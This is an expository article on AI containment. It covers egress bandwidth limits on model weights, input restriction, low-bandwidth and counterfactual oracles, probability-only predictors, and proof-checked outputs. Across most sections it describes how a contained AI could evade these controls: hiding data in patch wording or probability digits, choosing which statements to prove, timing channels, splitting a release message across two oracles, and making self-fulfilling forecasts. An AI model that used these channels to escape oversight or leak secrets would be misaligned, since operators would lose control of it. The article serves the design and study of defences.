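The engineer needs the fix but has little use for the information carried by its wording. A rate limit applies to the total number of bits released, and the wording may account for only 10 of the patch's 12,800 bits, so a limit strict enough to exclude that information would also block the fix.

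Programmers' normal habits reduce how much a model can hide in a patch. If they choose the first option 90% of the time in each of the ten places, each choice has an entropy of 0.47 bits. A model that has to match those habits to avoid suspicion could send at most about 4.7 bits per patch. A converter like the one that renames variables could remove more, but it would have to recognize that all 1,024 versions are equivalent. That is possible when versions differ in the order of two lines but much harder when they differ in how they explain something in English. The converter also can't remove a message carried by the content, such as the model's choice among several correct ways to fix the crash.

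### How developers use egress limits to protect weights

A limit on quantity works best for protecting a model's weights, because they are much larger than the answers people want. In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt suggested capping the total data that leaves the servers running a model. A low enough cap would prevent even an attacker who fully controlled those servers from sending the weights out over the network, while still letting customers use the model.

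This idea is appealing because it doesn't depend on the method of attack. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues studied how to secure weights in a 2024 report for RAND, a US research organization. They identified 38 distinct attack vectors, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. Blocking all 38 would be hard. But as Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes of anything. Ten gigabytes is 1% of a terabyte of weights, and enough for about six million forty-line patches.

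Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted a version of this in May 2025. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes "preliminary" egress bandwidth controls on the environments that hold the company's model weights. They were among more than 100 new security controls, and Anthropic considered them more experimental than the rest. It hoped eventually to set the limits low enough that even an attacker who had broken into much of the system would find it very difficult to extract the weights before someone noticed. It did not publish a figure for the limit.

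Setting limits also forced Anthropic to learn how data was leaving its systems, which improved its ability to detect attacks. Anthropic saw the controls as preparation for moving weights to air-gapped networks, which it thought it might eventually have to do. Its security standard was meant to protect against criminals, corporate spies and insiders with little access. It did not cover state attackers who target the company specifically or insiders who can reach the weights.

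Anthropic has since given outsiders somewhat more to examine. The risk report it published in February 2026 has an appendix on the security of its model weights. In April 2026, it authorized its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, to request external reviews of its risk reports.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the highest of RAND's five security levels, goes further. That level is supposed to withstand the most capable state attackers. The standard puts model weights in "weight enclaves", isolated parts of an air-gapped network, and uses hardware to cap the rate at which data leaves each enclave. The cap would still hold if attackers got past the monitoring. Thiergart and colleagues note that this approach relies on the weights being much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary, and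 they call for other controls where that is not the case.

They also suggest ways to stay under the cap. Operators can remove a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, combine results before sending them, or send out only a plan for an experiment and have a less capable model outside the enclave carry it out. The cap might still make it infeasible to train one model across several sites, because larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted disks.

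A company can calculate its limit from the size of its model and how long the weights must stay safe. To protect a terabyte of weights for a year, it would have to keep the outgoing rate below about 250,000 bits per second. But *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that attackers could compress weights 16 times or more, which could cut a theft from months to days. Allowing for a factor of 16 lowers the limit to about 16,000 bits per second, which is still enough to send more than one forty-line patch every second. This limit might slow a service with millions of users, but a single engineer would never notice it.

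Defenders can use compression too. Rinberg and colleagues had a large model rewrite its solutions as briefly as possible and then compressed the text, which brought it down to less than 4% of its original size. They also tested a method that sends only 10 bits. A small model attempted a problem and wrote ten yes-or-no questions about its solution, the large model answered them, and the small model revised its work. On problems that the small model had failed and a larger one had solved, this corrected 23% to 72% of the errors on easier tests and 7% to 38% on harder ones.

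The 10 bits account for less of the improvement than those figures suggest. When the small model answered its own questions, it corrected 19% of its errors on one set of simple math problems, compared with 23% when the large model answered. On a set of competition problems, it corrected 11% alone and 7% with the large model's answers. The 72% comes from a set of only 12 problems. The large model also had access to the correct solution while it answered, which it wouldn't have in real use. Still, the experiments show that very few bits can carry some useful help, at least for problems with definite answers. Rinberg and colleagues suggest stricter limits for more capable models, with a smaller model outside writing the full text.

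A network limit also doesn't stop an engineer from carrying data out by hand. An ordinary one-terabyte drive could hold the whole model, so one trip out of the locked room would be enough. The company could allow only write-once discs of 700 megabytes, but it would have to count them. Removing the model one disc at a time would then take more than 1,400 trips, or 90 if an attacker had compressed the weights 16 times.

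Other valuable secrets are much smaller than weights. RAND warns in a follow-up report that algorithmic insights, such as a better way to train a model, can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. A paragraph may be enough to explain one. Thiergart and colleagues want to protect a model's outputs too, since a competitor who collects enough of them can train an imitation on them. An egress limit slows that collection only as much as it slows legitimate use.

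### Limiting what the AI takes in

Operators can also restrict what enters the system, most simply by withholding the secret. If the model has never received a customer's record, in training or since, it can't reveal the record except by guessing, however many bits it sends. This fits a general rule in information theory that processing data can't increase its mutual information with a secret. The engineer could give the AI made-up payments instead of real ones and stop worrying that hidden messages in variable names will leak customer data. But some crashes happen only with real data, and the AI might never see what causes them.

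A more ambitious proposal would keep an AI's total information about the outside world below the amount it needs to escape or do serious damage. Supporters hope this limit would work however intelligent the AI is. They draw on a theorem from Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd about control systems such as thermostats, which limits how much a controller can reduce a system's entropy, or the uncertainty about its state. Each bit of information the controller gathers about the system lets it reduce that entropy by at most one bit more than it could without that information.

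If a lock has 1,024 equally likely combinations, an AI that knows nothing about the right one has one chance in 1,024 of opening it on the first try. With 5 bits of information, its best possible chance is 32 in 1,024, and it needs 10 bits to be certain. Greater intelligence doesn't improve these odds if the AI gets only one try and the combination is truly random. With more tries, it learns something from each failure.

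Critics of the proposal point out that a few bits of input can give an AI a lot of influence, because a short password can unlock a very long message. The reply is that the password helps only if the AI can then read the message, and operators who limit all inputs would limit that too. This reply holds if the limit covers everything the AI can learn afterward. But the password might also unlock something that does harm without the AI receiving any further input, and a limit on later inputs would not prevent that.

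The larger difficulty is that a language model already contains a great deal of information about people, computers and security, learned from trillions of words of training text. Limiting its input after training doesn't remove that information. Bits that arrive by accident are also hard to count. A camera meant to read typed instructions might pick up vibrations from voices in the next room, and the source code the engineer supplies reveals how her company's network is set up.

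Delaying information is a more modest option. An AI that receives only data at least a day old can still study last month's failed payments, but exploiting a price or a security flaw that changes by the hour is much harder. The delay would also make the AI less useful for stopping an attack in progress.

### When does limiting information limit harm?

One kind of harm, the disclosure of a secret, has an exact bound. If a secret has N equally likely values, a message of k bits can raise an outsider's chance of guessing it from 1/N to at most 2ᵏ/N. If 20 bits of a 128-bit key leak, 2¹⁰⁸ possibilities remain, which is still too many to search. If 100 bits leak, 2²⁸ remain, or about 268 million, which an ordinary computer can try within minutes. A limit can therefore stop protecting a key well before the whole key is out, and a single bit is enough to reveal a yes-or-no diagnosis.

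The bound doesn't apply to harm from what people do with an answer. The line in the patch that lets a stranger log in without a password might be forty characters long, or 320 bits, and it does the same damage whether it takes a second or an hour to arrive. If an operator asks whether a valve is safe to open and the AI wrongly answers yes, that one-bit answer can cause an explosion.

A limit of k bits still restricts an AI to at most 2ᵏ possible messages. With one bit there are two, and operators can think through the consequences of both before they ask the question. With ten bits there are 1,024, which a patient team might check, but nobody could list every possible forty-line patch.

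## Are short or fixed answers safe?

Short or fixed answers are safer than free text because operators can review every possible answer in advance, but they can still do harm. Many such answers together can carry as much information as one long answer, and people act on what an oracle tells them. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom reviewed ways to control oracles and concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but still potentially dangerous.

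*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposed two designs meant to keep an oracle useful while removing its reasons or its means to manipulate people. A low-bandwidth oracle can only choose from a list of approved answers. A counterfactual oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer.

### A model that assumes the worst

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the AI can affect the outside only through its answers. They also assume that it seeks release, because getting out earns the highest possible reward (the score it tries to maximize), and that at least one possible output would eventually lead people to let it out. An AI free to output anything will choose that one, whatever the question was.

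The output might be a threat, a bribe or helpful-looking advice whose effects appear much later. Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed outputs could be this dangerous because nobody knew how capable future systems would become or how easily they could manipulate people. A design that is safe with the strongest AI should also be safe with weaker ones.

The model makes pessimistic assumptions about the AI, but the only harm it covers is escape. An answer that led to the destruction of a factory would still count as safe if the AI stayed contained.

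### Choosing from an approved list

The strictest low-bandwidth oracle can answer only "yes" or "no". Operators who want longer answers could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow anything shorter, but nobody knows that length. Babcock and colleagues wanted to limit an AI to messages too simple to manipulate people, but they left open how much information such messages could hold.

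If every entry on the list really is safe, the list protects people whatever the AI wants. The reward has a different purpose, which is to make the AI choose a good entry. For a list of n stocks, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest

R = (n − r) / (n − 1)

where r is the chosen stock's actual rank at the end of the week. With five stocks, naming the best performer earns 1, the second-best 0.75 and the worst 0.

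The AI should care only about the reward for the current question. If it cared about the total over many questions, it might give a poor answer to one question to gain more from later ones. It could also build up a message over several answers. Twenty yes-or-no answers can form 1,048,576 different sequences, and one of those might be a message that gets the AI released.

Giving an answer can also change which answer is right. Suppose three stocks would rise by 5%, 4% and 1% if the oracle kept silent, and naming a stock attracts buyers who add half a percentage point. Naming the second stock takes it only to 4.5%, so the first is the only right answer. If naming a stock adds two points instead, naming the second takes it to 6%, ahead of the first at 5%. Either stock is then a right answer, and the oracle's reward gives it no reason to prefer one, so any other goal it has could determine which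 one it names.

Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore want questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning that the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle gives it. Operators have to judge this before they ask, so they need some knowledge of how people will react. A question about last month's payments meets the condition because no answer can change them.

Some good answers are hard to recognize even afterward. If a company asks an oracle which research project to fund and then funds only that one, it can't tell whether another would have done better. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding a project chosen at random from the candidates, then rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. This requires paying for a second project, and a single random project is a noisy baseline. How much better one project did than the other can also be a matter of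 opinion.

### Why two safe halves may not make a safe whole

Suppose operators trust any message of up to 5 bits, which allows 32 different answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and needs 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. Each oracle would choose from a list of 32 safe entries, and together the two halves could form any of the 1,024 answers. The operators would have checked at most 64 halves and none of the full answers.

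For example, a company might ask two oracles for the ingredients of a new cleaning product, with each naming one from the same list of 32. Bleach and ammonia are ordinary cleaners that could both be on the list, but they give off toxic gas when mixed. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's version, the two halves form a message that gets both oracles released. Neither half would achieve this alone, but each oracle can send its part if it can predict what the other will send.

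The method is safer when operators can check the first half of the answer before they ask for the second. Say the engineer's payment program has 32 modules with 32 functions each, and one of the 1,024 functions causes the crash. She asks the first oracle for the module and replaces that module with an older version. If the crashes stop, the answer was right. She rewards the oracle, shuts it down and asks a second one for the function. The first oracle has already received all the reward it can get, so it gains nothing by cooperating with the second.

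This doesn't work for the cleaning product, because nobody can score one ingredient without knowing the other. Checking each half separately also wouldn't prevent a bad combination that arises by accident, so somebody still has to check the complete answer.

### Rewarding only the answers nobody reads

The counterfactual oracle needs no list of approved answers, and operators can ask it several questions at once. Its safety depends on when it receives its reward. Suppose the engineer wants to know how many payments will fail next week:

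1. The oracle gives a number.
2. A random draw decides whether to hide that number. Hiding it is called an erasure event, and here it has a 5% chance.
3. If there is no erasure, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero. Only then does the engineer read the number.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the number. An automatic system waits until the week is over, counts the failed payments and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

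The reward is

R = I(E) · S(F, o)

where I(E) is 1 if the erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't, F is the true number of failures, o is the oracle's answer and S is a scoring rule. An answer that persuaded the engineer to release the AI would earn nothing, because the oracle would already have stopped with a reward of zero.

S has to be a proper scoring rule, one whose average is highest when the oracle reports the value it expects. A common choice is the negative squared error, −(F − o)². If 100 and 200 failures are equally likely, answering 150 scores −2,500 on average, answering 120 scores −3,400 and answering 100 scores −5,000. Under this rule, the oracle would do best if no erasure happened, so it must have no influence over the draw.

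Since only erasures earn a reward, the best answer is the number of failures to expect if nobody reads the forecast. That can differ from what happens once people do read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated the difference with 26 fictional companies, whose profits ran from 0 to 25 when the forecast stayed hidden. A small neural network learned to predict these profits from erasures alone. When a forecast was public, investors and customers reacted to it, and the company earned 70% of its original profit plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would have earned 6, the oracle predicts 6 and the company earns

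0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8

The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones. Under these rules, every company with a published forecast of a profit ends up earning 30% more than predicted. The forecasts still rank the companies correctly, so an investor could use them to choose the most profitable one, but not to predict its tax bill.

A forecast of 10.5 for the same company would also have come true, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. Rewarding the oracle for accuracy after publication would encourage such self-fulfilling forecasts, and the results could be much worse than a wrong profit figure. Suppose a bank has a 20% chance of failing if its customers stay calm and a 99% chance if they all withdraw their money. They stay calm after a forecast of 20% and panic after a forecast of 99%, so both forecasts are correct once published. The average squared error is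 0.16 for the first and about 0.01 for the second. An oracle rewarded only for accuracy would therefore do better by forecasting 99% and causing the panic, while a counterfactual oracle would forecast 20%.

Researchers have also tried to improve the scoring rules. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) distinguishes forecasts that earn the highest expected score from those that match the forecaster's beliefs once the forecast is published, and it develops new rules for yes-or-no events. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes zero-sum competition between predictors.

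Users may want a warning to turn out wrong after it is published. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true. If the oracle forecasts an 80% chance that a pump will break and a crew repairs it in time, the forecast was useful even though the pump still works.

### Why must the erasures be real?

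The quality of the oracle's answers depends on the scores it gets in erasures, and those scores require real outcomes. If a hospital asks whether a new treatment works, then after an erasure it must give the treatment to patients without having read the answer, and measure the result. If it never does, the automatic system cannot score the answer, and the oracle has no incentive to be right.

When an answer is erased, the engineer also has to do without it rather than ask a second oracle the same question. The first oracle might anticipate that she would ask the second, and its best answer would then be a forecast for a world in which she reads the second oracle's answer. If an answer is worth $10,000 to her company, a 5% chance of erasure costs an average of $500 per question. Making erasures rarer lowers this cost but slows learning, because at a 1% chance the company would need about 50,000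 questions to get 500 scored answers.

These requirements rule out many questions. The design can't tell a company how much it will earn after publishing the forecast. An answer about the climate in 2100 couldn't be scored for decades. The design is also a poor way to get the engineer's forty-line patch. To score the patch after an erasure, an automatic system would have to install code nobody had read, and a score based on crashes wouldn't detect a line that lets strangers log in.

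*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant where the erasures happen only inside the AI's planning model. The AI works out its answer as if nobody would read it, but people always read it, so users never lose an answer. However, the operators lose the direct test that real erasures provide.

### An AI that returns only probabilities

Both of Armstrong and O'Rourke's designs start with an AI that may have the goal of escaping. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed training an AI without such goals. Their "Scientist AI" would estimate the probability that a statement is true, given some evidence. It would learn from a fixed set of data, receive no reward for the effects of its answers, and keep no memory between questions.

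The proposal borrows the counterfactual idea but puts it in the question, so a user could ask for the probability that the bank will fail if the AI's answer is deleted immediately. This avoids actually erasing answers, but it fails if the AI's data rule out the imagined situation. The probability of A given B is the probability of both divided by the probability of B, so if B is impossible, the formula becomes zero divided by zero and any answer fits. Bengio and colleagues worried that a hidden goal could then determine the probability the AI reports. They suggested having a second copy of the AI judge whether revealing an answer would do harm.

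*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) made the proposal more precise. A separate program decides whether to release each probability or return "no prediction". It uses the predictor to estimate how likely a specified harm is under each option, then compares the log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p). If releasing an answer raises the chance of harm from 1% to 2%, the log-odds rise by about 0.7, so a program with a threshold of 0.5 would withhold the answer.

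This program also deals with forecasts that change their own outcomes. It looks for a probability that the predictor would still give after accounting for its release. For the bank, both 20% and 99% qualify, and the program can choose the one with less predicted harm. In other cases, no such probability exists. Suppose the repair crew fixes the pump after any forecast of 50% or more, which cuts the risk of a breakdown from 80% to 10%. Then every forecast is wrong once released. If the program chose the whole percentage with the smallest error, it would release 49%, and the crew would leave the pump alone. Under a rule that favored less harm, it would release a forecast of at least 50%. Bengio and Richardson's team permits both kinds of rule, provided that they are explicit and people audit them.

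Their central result is a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Predictors are grouped by how similar their errors are on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most R × C, or one in a million.

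Neither number can be computed directly in practice. Bengio and Richardson's team argues that R should be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, an AI checking the safety of a mental-health chatbot would have to make 10,000 dangerous misjudgments to cause such harm. If each misjudgment independently had a 1% chance of occurring, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They call that figure illustrative and don't rely on independence. They are right not to, because a single mistaken belief about mental health could produce thousands of wrong judgments at once.

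The argument leaves out a lot that matters for release. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), from the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, excludes deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes and larger systems built on the predictor. If the predictor makes an honest mistake and gives a 99% chance that a valve is safe to open, the bound doesn't apply. The paper also sets requirements for preparing the training data but doesn't supply a finished method. Rob Wiblin, introducing an interview with Bengio, reported that critics doubt the approach would be so solid in practice and think it may arrive too late to matter.

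### Do the assumptions hold?

Operators can list safe answers only if they know how people will use them. The word "open" is usually harmless, for example, but it can be dangerous when it refers to a valve. Because the same list may be safe for one question and dangerous for the next, operators have to review the question as well as the answers. This is practical for a few options with clear consequences, but much harder when the options are new. With 1,024 untested chemicals, for example, the company is asking partly to find out which ones are dangerous.

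The counterfactual oracle depends more than the approved list on the AI's goals following its reward. Bengio and colleagues' 2025 paper describes goal misgeneralization, in which an AI learns a goal that produces good behavior in training but different behavior in use. Suppose a counterfactual oracle has learned to care about the company's share price. It could give a misleading answer, losing some reward in the 5% of cases with an erasure to gain influence in the other 95%. Training should discourage this if the lie makes the AI's forecasts inaccurate, but it may not remove a tendency that appears only on unfamiliar questions. An approved list still limits what such an AI can output, though the AI could choose the worst entry.

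The AI's training may also reward more than accuracy. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that training a model to please people teaches it to care about the consequences of its outputs. This is a problem for Armstrong and O'Rourke's suggestion that people could reward an oracle based on their opinion of its choice. The oracle might learn to name the research project that the judges already liked.

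None of these designs prevents users from acting on a harmful "yes". The oracle may lose its reward after the valve explodes, but that protects future users at most. A bare answer also gives the operator no reasons to examine, though it leaves the AI less room to persuade a reviewer. For actions that people can't undo, the operator needs evidence from another source, such as a pressure gauge.

Many individually safe answers can also add up to harm. Bengio and Richardson's team acknowledges this possibility and treats the combined effect as something developers must check separately. If each answer raised the log-odds of harm by 0.01 and these increases added together, a 0.1% risk would grow to about 13% after 500 answers.

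Removing the AI's memory between questions helps, but a question can still reveal earlier answers. If the engineer writes "you told me yesterday that the fault was in module 7", she tells the AI what it answered before. The 2025 paper recommends not mentioning the AI in questions where possible. That would slow a long investigation, since she would have to rewrite each finding as a plain fact.

### What work can each type of answer do?

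The four main formats permit different work, and they also differ in how much they can carry:

| Answer | Possible answers | Most information | What the engineer could ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit | Is the fault in this half of the program? |
| Choice from a list of 32 | 32 | 5 bits | Which module contains the fault? |
| Whole percentage from 0 to 100 | 101 | 6.7 bits | How likely is this patch to cause another fault? |
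| Ranking of 10 items | 3,628,800 | 21.8 bits | In what order should we test these fixes? |

Yes-or-no answers work well for searching and sorting. An engineer can find one bad function among 1,024 with ten questions by asking each time whether it is in the first half of those remaining. Yes-or-no answers are also enough to decide whether a scan needs a doctor's attention or a transaction needs an investigation. But a "no" gives little guidance on what to do instead, and a "yes" doesn't show how confident the AI is.

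Having the AI choose from a list is useful when people can write good options but can't easily tell which is best. Three programmers could each write a patch, and the isolated AI could name the one to use. The company would get some benefit from a stronger AI without running any code the AI wrote. The AI can't suggest a fourth patch, so the list should include "none of these".

Numerical answers let users weigh risks. *AI Safety* (2026) describes using the Scientist AI's predictor to estimate the chances that a patch will fix a vulnerability, interrupt an essential service or introduce another weakness. A separate program then compares these estimates with limits set in advance. Numerical answers can also guide research. Under the 2025 proposal, experiments would be chosen by how much they are expected to reduce uncertainty about which competing theory is correct, and people would carry them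 out.

Operators should round the numbers they release. A probability is often stored in 64 bits, so two of them could hold most or all of a 128-bit encryption key, and few readers would notice anything odd in the last digits. A probability rounded to a whole percentage carries less than 7 bits and is precise enough for most decisions.

A ranking gives people a second choice if the first one fails, so it suits lists of drug candidates, software faults or job applicants. But the amount of information it can carry grows quickly with its length. A ranking of 35 items has enough possible orders to encode a 128-bit key. Releasing only the top three of the 35 cuts the capacity to about 15 bits and keeps most of the value for a laboratory that can run only three tests.

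None of these formats returns the forty-line patch directly, but probabilities could return it in pieces. Bengio and Richardson's team argues that their predictor could in principle reproduce a language model's next-word predictions. A program that repeatedly queried the predictor for the most probable next word could assemble a whole patch, even if every answer were in the approved format. To prevent this, operators would have to limit the number and kinds of questions as well as the form of each answer.

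## Can a machine check make a long output safe to use?

A machine check can make a very long output safe to use if people can define the harm precisely and the supplier can prove that the output avoids it. No approved list could hold every possible forty-line patch, but a small program can confirm a proof about a patch that nobody has read. The engineer then has to trust that program and the definition of harm, but not the AI. Most of the remaining risk is in the definition, because a proof covers only one stated property.

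### Proof-carrying code

Computer scientists George Necula and Peter Lee developed this idea in the 1990s. They wanted an operating system to run fast code from strangers in its kernel, the part with full control of the machine. Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, describes the procedure:

1. The receiver publishes a safety policy, which sets out what the code may do and what will be true when it starts.
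2. The supplier writes the code and a proof that it obeys the policy, and sends both.
3. The receiver calculates from the code itself what the proof has to establish, then checks that it does.
4. If the proof is valid, the receiver runs the code as often as it likes, with no further checks.

The third step stops a supplier from attaching a valid proof of something else. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, give the example of a kernel that keeps a table in which each user has a tag and a data word. A user's code may always read its own tag, but it may change the data word only if the tag isn't zero. Suppose the code reads the tag, stops if it is zero and otherwise writes to the data word. Working backward from the last instruction, the receiver's program derives this condition:

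may read the tag AND (if the tag ≠ 0, may write the data)

This follows directly from the policy, so the proof is short. If the supplier leaves out the test for zero, the condition becomes "may read the tag AND may write the data". The policy doesn't guarantee that, so no valid proof exists.

If an attacker alters the code or the proof in transit, the check will usually fail. If it passes anyway, the code still obeys the policy. The receiver therefore doesn't need to know who wrote the code, which is useful to the operators of an isolated AI.

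Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters, small programs that select which network messages an application receives. Checking each proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the receiver had to do it only once. Producing the proofs was harder. Necula and Lee automated this for their filters but considered it one of the most serious obstacles to wider use.

In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the basic rules of logic. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. AI has since made formal proofs much faster to produce. In 2026, Anthropic's AI wrote a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

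### Who read the proof of the Riemann hypothesis?

The largest test of this approach so far came on November 20, 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, and came without a readable paper. A person who read one line every ten seconds for 2,000 hours a year would need about 24 years to finish it.

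The next day, the communities that develop Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) applies four criteria that mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published on his blog eight days earlier. The formal statement has to match the conjecture, the code has to compile, it has to prove that exact statement, and the proof has to be valid.

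People had to judge the first criterion by reading. In ordinary notation, the statement is:

for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2

Here ζ is the Riemann zeta function, and someone also had to confirm that Mathlib defines it correctly. Experts had already vetted the definition and the statement being proved, and neither came from the AI that wrote the proof.

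The other thing to read was the list of axioms, the assumptions that Lean accepts without proof. A dishonest supplier could declare the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. Sutherland (2026) found in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

Programs did the remaining checks. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was identical to a copy of the statement in the community's own file. Several independent programs then checked the proof. One, con-leche, accepted nearly 1.5 million definitions and theorems in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on a large computer. Another, nanoda, took 28 minutes.

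On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to shorten the proof to about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, checked this version too, and six checkers accepted it in a run of about five hours. Nobody had to vet the statements again because they hadn't changed. Similarly, once the engineer's company has a good specification for its payment program, it can reuse it for every later patch.

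### Releasing only the verdict

Operators can run the checker inside isolation and release only its verdict. Suppose the engineer writes her own patch and wants to know whether it could ever charge a customer twice. She states the property formally, the AI looks for a proof, and a checker on a separate computer in the locked room tests any proof it finds. The engineer receives one bit, either "proved" or "not proved".

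When an oracle picks "yes" from an approved list, the user has to trust the AI's answer. With a proof checker, the AI can't get a "proved" verdict for a false statement unless the checker has a fault. But it can always get a "not proved" verdict by submitting a bad proof, so the user can rely only on "proved".

A dishonest AI could still use the verdicts to send a message. If the engineer submits 128 statements the AI can prove, the AI could encode a 128-bit encryption key by choosing which ones to prove. It could also signal through timing, since a longer proof takes longer to check. Operators can limit the number of statements and release each verdict at a fixed time.

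They should also avoid releasing error messages. When Sutherland ran older versions of two checkers, both declined the Riemann proof because they didn't support one of its constructions. Reporting "declined" as a third verdict would raise the capacity from 1 bit to about 1.6 bits per statement, and the AI could trigger that verdict deliberately.

The checking needs some protection, because compiling Lean code can run instructions hidden in it. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he put the files in a sandbox first, as he explains in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). For the Riemann proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities ran the final checks on an exported data file that lists the proof's steps and contains no code to run. Separating a guard's converter from its checker gives similar protection.

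Releasing only the verdict saves a great deal of capacity. The table uses the limit of 16,000 bits per second calculated earlier for protecting a terabyte of weights, and assumes forty characters per line:

| What leaves | Size | Time to send | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 1 bit | Under a millisecond | Use the theorem, if they trust the operators |
| Short proof (76,000 lines) | 24 million bits | 25 minutes | Repeat the check, study the method, reuse parts |
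| Original proof (17 million lines) | 5.4 billion bits | 4 days | The same, with far more to read |

The verdict alone is enough for some purposes. Mathematicians have published many results that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and a trustworthy verdict on the hypothesis would settle them all. Releasing only the verdict can also keep a dangerous method, such as an attack on a widely used cipher, inside the isolated system.

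But outsiders would have had to take Anthropic's word for it. With the Riemann proof, dozens of people compiled the files and got the same export. Cryptographic tools called zero-knowledge proofs can convince someone that a statement is true without revealing why. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* lists them among the tools that might let organizations check each other's proofs without exposing secrets, though she expects adapting them to this scale to take more research.

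A bare verdict also doesn't help anyone understand the proof, and understanding it is slow even with the full code. Rubinstein used several AI systems to write a guide to the proof. By November 22 the guide had reached 265 pages but still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years. Outsiders have at least been able to start. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into 14 components and links each one to the released code.

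Other people also lose the chance to build on the work. Mathlib has nearly 300,000 theorems, and anyone who needs one can cite it instead of proving it again. The Fermat proof included large pieces of supporting theory that other projects might use, according to Xena's *FLT* (2026). How much they can reuse depends on how well the AI wrote it. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) worry that rushing to formalize everything would waste resources and probably do lasting damage.

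A verdict isn't enough for the engineer's original request. If the AI writes the patch, its forty lines have to leave the isolated system, and only the proof can stay inside.

### What can a valid proof miss?

The property to be checked is easy to misstate. Buzzard gives this attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This is false in Lean, which counts 0 as a natural number, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, though nobody can prove it.

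An error that makes the property too weak is more dangerous, because the proof then succeeds. Suppose the engineer asks for a patch that keeps the program from ever crashing when two customers pay at the same moment. A patch that refuses every payment would satisfy this. So would one that fixes the crash but also lets a stranger log in without a password. She could add a requirement about passwords, but only if she thought of it. A patch whose variable names spell out a customer's record would also pass, because the names don't affect what the program does.

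People sometimes assume that a proof covers more than it does. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers, some with Lean code. Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that has been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a reader who assumed that every main theorem with accompanying Lean code had been proved in Lean would have been wrong about 13% of the time.

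The statement can also be too long to read comfortably. Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI, and Buzzard had not met anyone who had carefully checked the hardest ones. He thought the best evidence that the definitions were right was that Axiom's system had proved the theorem from them. That inference is reasonable if the AI is cooperative, but a hostile AI could choose definitions that make a false claim provable. Operators of an isolated AI should therefore write the definitions themselves or take them from a library that the AI can't change.

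A proof about software also depends on a simplified model of the computer. Necula and Lee left timing and the processor's cache, its fast temporary memory, among other details, out of their model because these were irrelevant to their safety policy. A program can satisfy that policy and still leak a secret through a covert channel that uses timing.

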